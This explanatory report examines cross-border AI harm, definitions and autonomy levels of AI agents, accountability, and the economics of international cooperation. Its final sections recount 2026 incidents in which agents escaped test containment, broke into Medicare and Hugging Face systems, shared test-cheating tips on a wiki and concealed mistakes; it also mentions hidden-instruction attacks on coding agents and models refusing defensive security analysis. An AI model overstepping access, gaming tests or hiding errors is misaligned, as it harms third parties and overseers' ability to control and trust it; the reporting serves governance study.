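# Cross-border AI risks, accountability for AI agents, and the reach of international cooperation

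## What do cross-border harm, AI agent and accountability mean?

Cross-border AI harm is harm that people in one country suffer from an artificial intelligence (AI) system that someone developed, deployed, ran or directed in another. It is a governance problem because the people harmed live under one country's laws and officials, while the people who could have prevented the harm often live under another's. AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, add a second problem because they can take actions that no person chose. Computer scientists, lawyers and diplomats all work on these problems, and they sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

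Cross-border harm can occur without an attacker or an AI agent. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, Oweke gives the example of cancer-detection algorithms trained on data from patients in high-income countries. The algorithms misdiagnose patients in the Global South because the data lacked their skin tones and disease profiles.

The definition is wide, perhaps too wide. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of scientists that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, reports that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Read strictly, the definition therefore covers nearly every harm that AI does in other countries. The hard cases are a smaller group, in which the victim's own government needs help from abroad to stop the harm, find out what happened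 or obtain compensation.

### From chatbot to agent

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input into a prediction, a text or a decision. An AI system is built around a model and includes the parts people need to use it, such as a chat window and a filter for harmful content. With a chatbot, a person types a question, the model answers, and the person decides what to do with the answer.

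An AI agent can take many steps to carry out a person's request. Software around the model, which engineers call a harness, connects it to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code, and runs the model in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, divides the loop into three steps: gather context, take an action and observe the outcome. The agent repeats these steps until it reaches its goal, hits a limit or meets a rule that requires it to wait for a person. Someone who asks an agent to book the cheapest freight chooses the goal but may never see the many steps the agent takes to reach it.

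*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. A person can ignore a bad recommendation, but has no such chance when the system makes the trade itself. Both systems may use the same model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that what an agent can do varies hugely with the tools and environment people give it, so a regulator who tests the model alone learns only part of what the agent could do.

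There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds that leading companies still differ. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares the definitions in eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and reports technical inaccuracies in every one.

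That is awkward for anyone drafting a statute, but it is less of an obstacle to cooperation between countries, because bodies that write for an international audience now define agents in similar ways. The UN's scientists describe a computer system that plans and acts autonomously towards goals with the tools it has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which academics in Beijing and Cambridge led, add that there is little human intervention or oversight. Together they give a workable definition: an AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal, using tools, with little human intervention.

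Several agents that interact form a multi-agent system, whether or not one organisation runs them all. A company might split a task among ten of its own agents, or its agent might negotiate with someone else's agent abroad. Writers use the term "agentic AI" less consistently. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), generally uses it for a co-ordinated group of agents, while many other writers use it for a single agent.

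### Autonomy as a matter of degree

"Little human intervention" covers a range of autonomy, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade from 0 to 5 by adapting the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles. At level 0, an AI system can do only what its principal (the person or group it acts for) dictates. At level 3, it does most tasks alone but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At level 5, it does everything without oversight or control. They advise against level 5 unless developers have contained what the system can affect, limited its capabilities and aligned it robustly with human aims.

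Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent's autonomy by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their example is a request for help understanding generative AI's effect on the American economy, with the same model and tools in every case and only the user's role changing. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and the user does the planning. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over at any moment. When the user is a consultant, the agent carries out the plan and asks the user for advice, and the user may have no way to take control. Approvers and observers are even less involved.

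The exercise supports their main claim, that autonomy is a design decision and does not simply follow from capability. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which they say grows or shrinks with the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator could run all day unsupervised, while one with a browser and a company's bank login could ask permission before every step. If they are right, an autonomous action usually follows from an earlier human choice about how much to let the agent do alone, and an investigator can ask who made that choice.

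Keeping people involved does not always give them control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that having a human review every step does not automatically improve outcomes. People who handle permission requests all day can start approving them without checking them carefully.

### One agent, four countries

Definitions like these describe a machine but not the people responsible for it. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the UN report's definition of AI for this omission, and notes that the same report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. He has a point where accountability is concerned, so the invented case that follows includes those people.

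A company in country A trains a model and builds a purchasing agent on it. A freight broker in country B uses the agent, and one of the broker's employees asks it to secure warehouse space at short notice. The agent runs on rented servers in country C. It finds a warehouse business in country D whose online booking system shows no free space, discovers that a malformed request gets past the availability check, and uses one to book anyway. The booking overwrites two weeks of other customers' orders, and the warehouse business loses those sales. The agent did this without instructions from anyone in A, B or C, and at first nobody in D knows that an agent did it. The case is fictional, but parts of it resemble real agent incidents of 2026.

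| Role | In the example | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the model on which the system runs | The company in A | Train and test the agent not to force its way past checks |
| Deployer: puts the system to work for its own purposes or its customers | The freight broker in B | Restrict the agent's permissions, or require approval for each booking |
| User: makes the request | The broker's employee in B | Word the request more narrowly and watch the run |
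| Server host | The hosting company in C | Keep records and cut the agent off |
| Operator of the affected system | The software firm in D that runs the booking system | Repair the faulty check and keep back-ups |
| Injured person | The warehouse business in D | Very little |

Usage varies here too. In EU law, the "provider" is whoever places a model or system on the market, which in the example is the company in A. Feng and colleagues count whoever issues the initial request as the user, so the user need not be human. In a multi-agent system, it is commonly another agent.

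The warehouse owner is exposed and nearly powerless, which matches what experts expect of AI risks in general. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading each other's reasons. They held developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks, and judged users and the wider public most vulnerable. The paper concludes that this mismatch produces misaligned incentives. The ratings are opinions and don't measure who has actually suffered. A border can only make the mismatch worse, because the warehouse owner in D has no vote in A, B or C.

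If the company in A had released an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, the broker could have built the agent itself. The company in A could not then have monitored the agent or switched it off.

### Accountability, responsibility, liability and jurisdiction

The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, which deals with the first three of these words, calls them "closely related yet different" and says their meanings vary between cultures and languages. This is a practical difficulty when four countries are involved.

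Accountability means having to explain an action to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. In a cross-border case, there is often no such person or institution. The broker in B answers to its own regulator and shareholders, none of whom lost anything in D.

Responsibility is the looser idea of whose job it was to prevent the harm. Saeri and colleagues divide it into who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. In the warehouse case, the software firm in D could have repaired the faulty check, but many people would say the broker or the developer had the duty to keep the agent within its limits.

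Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. The law can impose it on a party that did nothing wrong, and a liable company can pay a settlement without explaining what happened.

Singapore's government has published a framework for agents that combines the first two ideas. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, the framework advises that humans should remain accountable for what agents do, and that organisations should allocate duties clearly along the whole chain, including with outside model developers. That advice depends on traceability, the ability to link an action to the agent that took it and to the people behind the agent, but the records in D might show only a network address in C.

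Jurisdiction is the legal power of a state, court or regulator over a person, an act or a thing. A court in D may well claim jurisdiction over damage that happened there. But it cannot send officers into C to collect the server records, or take money from the broker's bank in B, without those countries' help.

Sometimes a state itself may be accountable for harm involving an AI agent. Attribution, in the law of state responsibility, means treating conduct as the act of a state, as when a government agency directs the agent. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory. Staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, write in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* that international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise this due diligence over agents that companies develop or deploy on their territory.

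### Three kinds of cooperation

Risk identification means finding, testing and assessing what could go wrong. Health experts have long done this across borders for influenza. Laboratories around the world share virus samples and data through the World Health Organization. Twice a year, its experts use them to recommend strains for the next vaccines.

Harm mitigation means preventing harm, or limiting it once it has begun. When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in April 2010, forecasters at Britain's Met Office predicted where the ash would drift, and authorities across much of Europe closed their airspace.

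Follow-on processes start once someone has found a risk or suffered harm, and they include reporting, investigation, remedy and further negotiation. After an international air accident, the country where it happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft is registered and where its airline, designer and manufacturer are based may each send a representative, under rules annexed to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation. No treaty gives investigators from D a comparable right to meet the engineers in A.

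An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm. The World Internet Conference team reviewed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The reviewers relied on public information, so they would have missed any non-public channels between security agencies, but a business in D could not have used those channels.

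### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments first took up the question at a summit in November 2023, when they met at Bletchley Park in England for the AI Safety Summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, affirmed that many AI risks "are inherently international in nature" and are therefore best addressed together. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024, and later summits returned to the subject.

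The agenda that followed was narrower than this sentence. The governments resolved to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern" and build a common scientific understanding of them. To mitigate these risks, they promised "respective risk-based policies across our countries", leaving each government to its own laws, with collaboration "as appropriate". They set out no procedure for investigating an incident or compensating anyone abroad. They did not mention agents, although they worried about "unintended issues of control" in the most capable systems.

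They also gave no reason for the word "inherently", which does not fit every AI harm. If a town council's own staff build a faulty system for paying housing benefit, the victims are the town's residents, and they can take the council to a local court.

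## Why do harms from AI cross borders?

With many AI products, unlike the town council's benefits system, the makers and the people harmed are under different governments. This can happen in several ways, and how it happens affects what a government can do. For example, a government that can block an online service may be unable to stop a downloaded file.

### Services that anyone can reach

The simplest case is an online service. A company runs a model on its own servers and answers requests from almost anywhere, often without an office or importer in the user's country. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a regional mayor in Australia who considered suing the American company OpenAI for defamation after its chatbot ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead. If it had, the court would have had to decide whether it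 had jurisdiction over OpenAI, which country's law applied, and whether a company is responsible for a story its chatbot made up.

Because the company keeps the model, it can also repair the model for everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that outside evaluators found excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Users in many countries got both the fault and the repair from the same company, and no foreign government had to approve either.

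### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The company can stop offering the file, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

A downloaded model also loses many of the protections of a hosted one. Developers often put filters around a model to block dangerous requests, but anyone who runs their own copy can leave the filters out. Developers also train the model itself to refuse such requests, but users can undo this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that one person can do this and pass the altered model to many others. The original developer can't trace later misuse to a source.

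According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports an estimate that 1.2 million children across 11 countries in the Global South have had their pictures turned into sexualised deepfakes, though the figure does not separate open-weight tools from commercial apps. Police in one of these countries can arrest a local offender, but neither they nor the government of the country where a company trained an open-weight model can withdraw it.

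The largest open-weight models are harder to abuse, because running and fine-tuning them takes expensive hardware and expertise. Openness also has benefits. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the frontier. Still, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones, and calls their risks an "area of mutual interest", meaning that even rival countries have reason to work on them together. Few countries seem ready to do so. The World Internet Conference team found that fewer than 30% of countries had relatively stable arrangements in the category that includes governing open models, as it did for incident reporting.

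### Agents on other people's computers

An online service or a downloaded model usually causes harm in a country only if someone there uses it. An agent can cause harm without a local user because it can act on the computers of people who have never heard of it, as happened to the warehouse business in country D. In an example from Just Security, an agent that writes and runs code mistakenly leaves a security hole in a program. If people in ten countries use that program, all of them are exposed to attack.

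People can also point an agent at foreign targets on purpose. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that it had detected a group using its coding agent against about thirty organisations around the world, and that the group had broken into a few of them. Anthropic judged that the group worked for the Chinese state, and estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. If Anthropic is right, the attackers, the model and the victims were under different governments.

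Outsiders can also make an agent act against its owner. The UN's scientists report that attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts, by hiding instructions in documentation or code that the agents read. Typical rates may be much lower. But programmers around the world use the same public code, so an attacker who hides one instruction there can reach victims in other countries without knowing where they are.

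### Systems trained on one population and used on another

A diagnostic model learns which image features accompanied disease in the patients whose data the developer used. The developer of a cancer-detection algorithm like those Oweke describes may not notice who is missing from the data, because tests on more patients of the same kind will give good results. A hospital abroad then buys the system and gets more wrong diagnoses than it expected from the tests. Oweke blames the lack of shared standards for such systems and does not suggest bad faith.

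Safeguards can fail in the same way. The UN's scientists report that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. They add that protections against misuse may not fit local habits, and describe a possible scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. A company could miss these problems even if it tests its model thoroughly at home.

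An AI system used in one country can contribute to harm in another when it influences decisions about whether to send people there. Oweke worries about European authorities using AI to judge whether asylum seekers are credible or lying. A wrong result could lead authorities to send someone back to persecution outside Europe.

### Dependence on the same few models

Shared dependence makes each of these problems larger. According to the UN's scientists, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, and China had 15%. Of the 107 notable AI models produced that year, 59 came from American institutions and 35 from Chinese ones.

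Most states therefore depend on systems that the panel says they cannot "build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". Suppose a health ministry in one of them learns that a chatbot has given patients dangerous advice. It can question the local company that offers the chatbot, but without access to the underlying model, its experts may be unable to tell whether the fault is in the model or in the company's software. If the model is at fault, other products built on it may well have the same problem, including products in countries that have not yet noticed. The ministry has to rely on the developer's account of the problem and wait for the developer to fix it. According to the panel, even government experts who examine leading models mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

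A country can also suddenly lose access to a model because of another government's decision. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Access had returned by 1 July, after the department lifted the controls, which it had never explained, Zafar reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026). Americans lost access too, but the government that imposed the controls was their own, so they could complain to it.

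Open-weight models offer some protection here. The UN's scientists note that nobody can revoke a model that a country has already downloaded, and that sensitive data can stay in the country. But a dangerous model can't be recalled either, so a government that fears losing access and a government that fears misuse may want opposite rules.

### Who pays for a safeguard?

Even a government that could prevent harm abroad may have little reason to. Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. In a hypothetical case, a company in country A sells an AI system worldwide. A safeguard would cost $10 million and prevent $30 million of expected harm, $6 million of it in country A and $24 million elsewhere.

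| Millions of dollars | Country A | Rest of the world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Cost of the safeguard | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Net benefit | −4 | 24 | 20 |

If country A's government counts only its own residents, it will not require the safeguard, because it would spend $10 million to save them $6 million. The world as a whole would gain $20 million from the safeguard. Such a government requires a safeguard only when the harm averted, multiplied by the share that falls on its own residents, exceeds the cost. Here, it would reject every safeguard that costs between $6 million and $30 million, though each would benefit the world as a whole.

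Other countries could pay the 4 million dollars that Country A is short, since together they would gain 24 million. But suppose that gain is split evenly among 24 countries, at 1 million each. None of them would cover the shortfall alone, and each would prefer that the others did. If all 24 contributed equally, each would owe about 170,000 dollars.

Countries could also trade safeguards instead of money. Suppose five countries are each home to a company whose product does 30 million of harm, spread evenly across the five. A country that acts alone still pays 10 million to avoid 6 million of harm to itself. If all five act, each pays 10 million and avoids 30 million. But any one of them could then drop its safeguard, saving 10 million and suffering only 6 million more harm, so the countries would need a way to check that the others had kept their word.

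The figures on concentration suggest that such a bargain is hard to strike for AI because most countries have no leading developer and therefore no safeguard to offer in return. Many also take no part in major discussions of AI governance. The UN's scientists cite a count by the UN's trade and development body that puts the number at 118, mostly in the Global South.

The example leaves out pressure from foreign markets. A company that sells abroad may lose foreign customers after an accident, or have to pay damages in a foreign court, so it may buy the safeguard without being ordered to by its own government. This pressure is strongest from large, rich markets, and it does little for the victims of a free model that strangers have modified.

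### Moving to a laxer country

Suppose country A requires the safeguard anyway. The company can comply for 10 million dollars or move to country Z, which has no such rule, for 4 million. If it moves, people in country A can still reach the service online, so they still suffer the 6 million of harm, and the country also loses the jobs and taxes. Legislators who foresee this may weaken the rule before any company moves, settling for a safeguard that costs less than 4 million even if it prevents far less harm.

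Lawyers call such a move regulatory arbitrage. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares it with merchants landing their goods just beyond a king's territory to escape his tax. Lancieri's *AI regulation* sets out a deliberately simple model in which a government decides whether to regulate conduct it thinks harms its citizens. Companies then adapt their products or try to evade the rules, and the government either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders.

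The last option is the main answer to arbitrage. If a law applies to everyone who serves customers in country A, a company that wants to keep those customers gains nothing by moving. A big market can make this work more easily than a small one, because a company might just leave the small one.

It is hard to know how often companies move to escape AI rules. Leaders who weaken a law because a company threatened to leave have little reason to say so, and a weak law may also reflect a sincere belief that a strict one would do more harm than good. Companies also differ in how easily they can move. A registered office can change country in weeks, while a large data centre needs land, power and years of construction. *AI Governance Day*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, nevertheless describes co-operation between countries as a way to reduce the risk that computing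 providers, as well as developers, will go where oversight is weaker.

### Is cross-border harm built into the supply chain?

Tran goes further, arguing that these mechanisms make cross-border harm a built-in feature of how companies make AI, and that such harm will become more frequent and more severe. The argument starts with foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build. Developers in many countries adapt the same foundation model for hospitals, banks and public offices, so an error in it spreads into different products and through each round of adaptation. The data, the computing power, the original developer and the later developers may all be in different countries, and the harm may occur in yet another.

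Older digital services crossed borders too, but Tran thinks they were easier to deal with. A cloud storage company has contracts and data centres, so a victim can usually find out who is responsible. Tran adds that countries with weak oversight can become sources of harm for countries with strong oversight, such as when faulty outputs from one system end up in another's training data. Liability laws that stop at the border would then miss much of the problem.

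I expect the contrast with cloud services to hold best for open-weight models. A company that hosts its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has contracts and servers and can switch the model off, much like a cloud storage provider. Tran infers from the structure of the industry that harm will become more frequent and more severe. This is plausible, but a count of incidents over time would be better evidence.

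A sceptic could reply that most AI harm is local in the ways that matter, and that national law is enough to deal with it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal supports this view, because justice was slow but did not require help from abroad. The tax authority, which used a self-learning model to help choose which benefit claims to check, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, the state set up a compensation scheme, and the national data protection authority later fined the tax authority.

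Local conditions can matter even when the technology comes from abroad. Oweke argues that for most countries the effects of AI will depend on how it becomes part of their own social and legal systems. The UN's scientific panel cites jobs as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The comparison is rough, since the American figure covers only young workers, but if the panel is right, a government worried about jobs can do a good deal at home.

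Tran's own example of a medical chatbot supports the reply only in part. A company in Southeast Asia builds the chatbot on an open model from the United States, and it gives patients inaccurate health information. Tran concedes that the local company's liability is relatively clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. So national law may well be enough for the injured patient, who can sue a company in the same country, and for the health ministry, which can order the chatbot offline. It is not enough to correct the underlying model or to warn other countries whose companies use it.

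### Which risks need international action?

Almost every AI system has a foreign component, so having one is a poor test. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses four factors that give states a reason to act together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the same four.

| Factor | What to ask | Example |
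|---|---|---|
| Cross-border externalities | Does much of the harm fall outside the country that could prevent it? | The safeguard with 80% of its benefit abroad |
| Regulatory arbitrage | Could a company escape a national rule by moving? | The move to country Z |
| Uneven governance capacity | Do some affected countries lack the experts or access to protect themselves? | The health ministry that cannot inspect the model |
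| Interoperability | Do differences between national rules cause trouble of their own? | One system with two risk ratings |

*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for common technical standards, warns that one country may class an AI system as low risk while another classes it as high risk. Companies then have to repeat assessments, and regulators cannot easily use each other's results.

Dennis and colleagues apply the factors to nine policy areas. They find strong benefits from international work in five: oversight of companies that supply computing power, records of where online content came from, model evaluations, incident monitoring, and procedures for managing risk. They find lower or mixed benefits in the other four: data privacy, records of where training data came from, chip distribution, and bias reduction. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre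 for Future Generations, one of the paper's partner organisations, recommends national rules or lighter international ones for these four.

The cancer-detection example is a case of bias that plainly crosses borders, but it is still compatible with the verdict on bias if the best remedy is local. A hospital can test a system on its own patients before buying it, and it knows more about those patients than an international committee does. Many hospitals cannot afford such tests, however, so they may need money, data or experts from abroad more than a common rule about bias.

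Whether a harm justifies international co-ordination also depends on its severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that co-ordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules and can involve long negotiations. In the invented example, an agreement is worth having only if it costs less than 20 million dollars to negotiate and enforce. One mayor's defamation claim would hardly justify new negotiations. A shared system for reporting incidents might, because countries could set it up once and use it whenever a widely used model turned out to be faulty.

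## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show?

A shared incident-reporting system helps only if someone notices an incident and tells the people it affected. In 2026, several American AI companies found that their agents had entered other organisations' computers during tests or research tasks without being asked to. Each company largely decided for itself what to investigate, whom to tell and when. The best-documented case with a foreign victim is a break-in at an Australian government website.

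### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, using an internal model without the usual safeguards of the company's public products. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body, and failed. Then, between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, it broke into the Medicare statistics website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page dates the breach to 18 June, the date in the United States at the time.

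OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister when the news broke, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent had accessed only aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He also said the system had not been compromised in any way, which is hard to reconcile with the agent having created a file on the server, unless he meant that it did no lasting damage.

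The dates caused more trouble than the data.

| From | To | Days | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breach, 19 June | OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | 54 at most | OpenAI's |
| OpenAI's internal record | Its email to Services Australia, 10 September | 29 at least | OpenAI's |
| The email | The prime minister's office learns of the breach, 19 September | 9 | The government's |
| The prime minister's office learns | The prime minister tells the public, 24 September | 5 | The government's |

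OpenAI was therefore responsible for 83 of the 92 days that passed before the prime minister's office knew, or about 90%. For up to 54 of those days, the company apparently did not know what its agent had done, and it found out only by reviewing records of billions of agent runs. For at least 29 more days, it knew but did not tell the agency. The split is approximate because OpenAI's security team had written the incident down by 12 August but may have known earlier, which would make the first delay shorter and the second longer.

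During the 29 days of the second delay, anyone else who found the weakness the agent had used could have used it too. Services Australia's staff confirmed in September that the weakness was still there, and OpenAI could have warned the agency during the delay.

The government's nine days began at 2.42 in the morning, when OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The email described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Nobody at the agency saw it until the following afternoon, about 35 hours later. The security team started checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. The news took four more days to reach the prime minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials. By then, some government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready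 to.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach 97 days after it happened, while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly. He warned that the agent might also have affected other government systems, according to AAP's *‘Unacceptable’: OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website* (2026). He set up a taskforce to examine whether the breach was illegal and whether existing law could handle such cases. OpenAI apologised the following week and promised its own Australian taskforce, as AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports.

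Australia's Parliament was already holding an inquiry into AI, and its committee called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Called To Appear At Australian AI Probe* (2026). *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was absent from the hearing in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who told the committee that the company's response "was not good enough". He explained that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned it was better to pass on partial information.

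Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to it. The government is considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome. It also plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

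### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the best-known incident of the year, OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, noticed within days but did not know whose agents had done it.

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill in an environment that OpenAI had meant to be closed. The company had reduced their safeguards to measure everything they could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in largely to agents that were stuck on very hard tasks and looked for the answers elsewhere. They ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied a limited amount of private data and took passwords and keys. Many of them already had the answers they needed and were trying to satisfy a further check that OpenAI's version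 of the test did not include, and the intrusion did not raise their scores.

Hugging Face's security tools, which use AI to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it had closed the weaknesses, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. It had also analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack. It still did not know which model was behind the agents, or even whether the attacker was using a company's hosted model or an open-weight model on private machines.

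OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had touched its data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an alert two days later about unusual activity in its own research systems led it to investigate. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When OpenAI got in touch on 20 July, it turned out that Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry. The two companies made the connection seven days after the intrusion ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

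OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the same hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

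The incident was only partly cross-border. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, although Hugging Face has French founders and an office in Paris. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, places the events in the United States, but this is weak evidence because AI writes the monitor's entries. OpenAI says the stolen credentials came from servers in four regions, but not where they were. Hugging Face advised its users, who are all over the world, to replace their access keys as a precaution. The agents also used accounts on four other services, which OpenAI (2026) did not name in its July updates.

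The clearest foreign element was the Chinese model that Hugging Face, the victim, used to analyse the attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work. Their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines.

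So the case is a poor test of cooperation between governments. It is better evidence about identification, because the conditions were unusually good. Both companies were in the same country, one was a customer of the other, and both had expert staff and detailed records. The models also kept running on OpenAI's computers while they worked on other people's, so OpenAI could shut them down once it knew what they were doing. If a stranger had been running a downloaded model, Hugging Face might have had nobody to compare records with.

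### What else did the companies disclose?

Outside researchers revealed a third incident. On 4 September, a team led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. People had made only about 20 edits to it in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's agents had used the wiki as a message board to swap tips for cheating on the company's tests. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. It did not say when it had learned of the episode, and it pointed to the lack of an industry standard for such disclosures (Fortune, 2026). Here too, the agents' developer and the affected site were in different countries, though the damage seems to have been slight.

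OpenAI then began to publish reports on cases of what it calls misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. The first six, published on 16 September, included attempts to hide mistakes, invent data and act without permission, all during training or testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By 16 October, OpenAI had reported 19 cases, dating from January to 6 October. Most were from May or June, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that the company had typically discovered or disclosed them months later. The four newest reports concerned events in June, three of which OpenAI did not know about until August or September.

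In one of those four, an agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had at first blocked it. OpenAI has not named the government. In another, an agent paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency, using wallet details it had found in public. Both agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, including doubts about whether the action was ethical or allowed, but went ahead.

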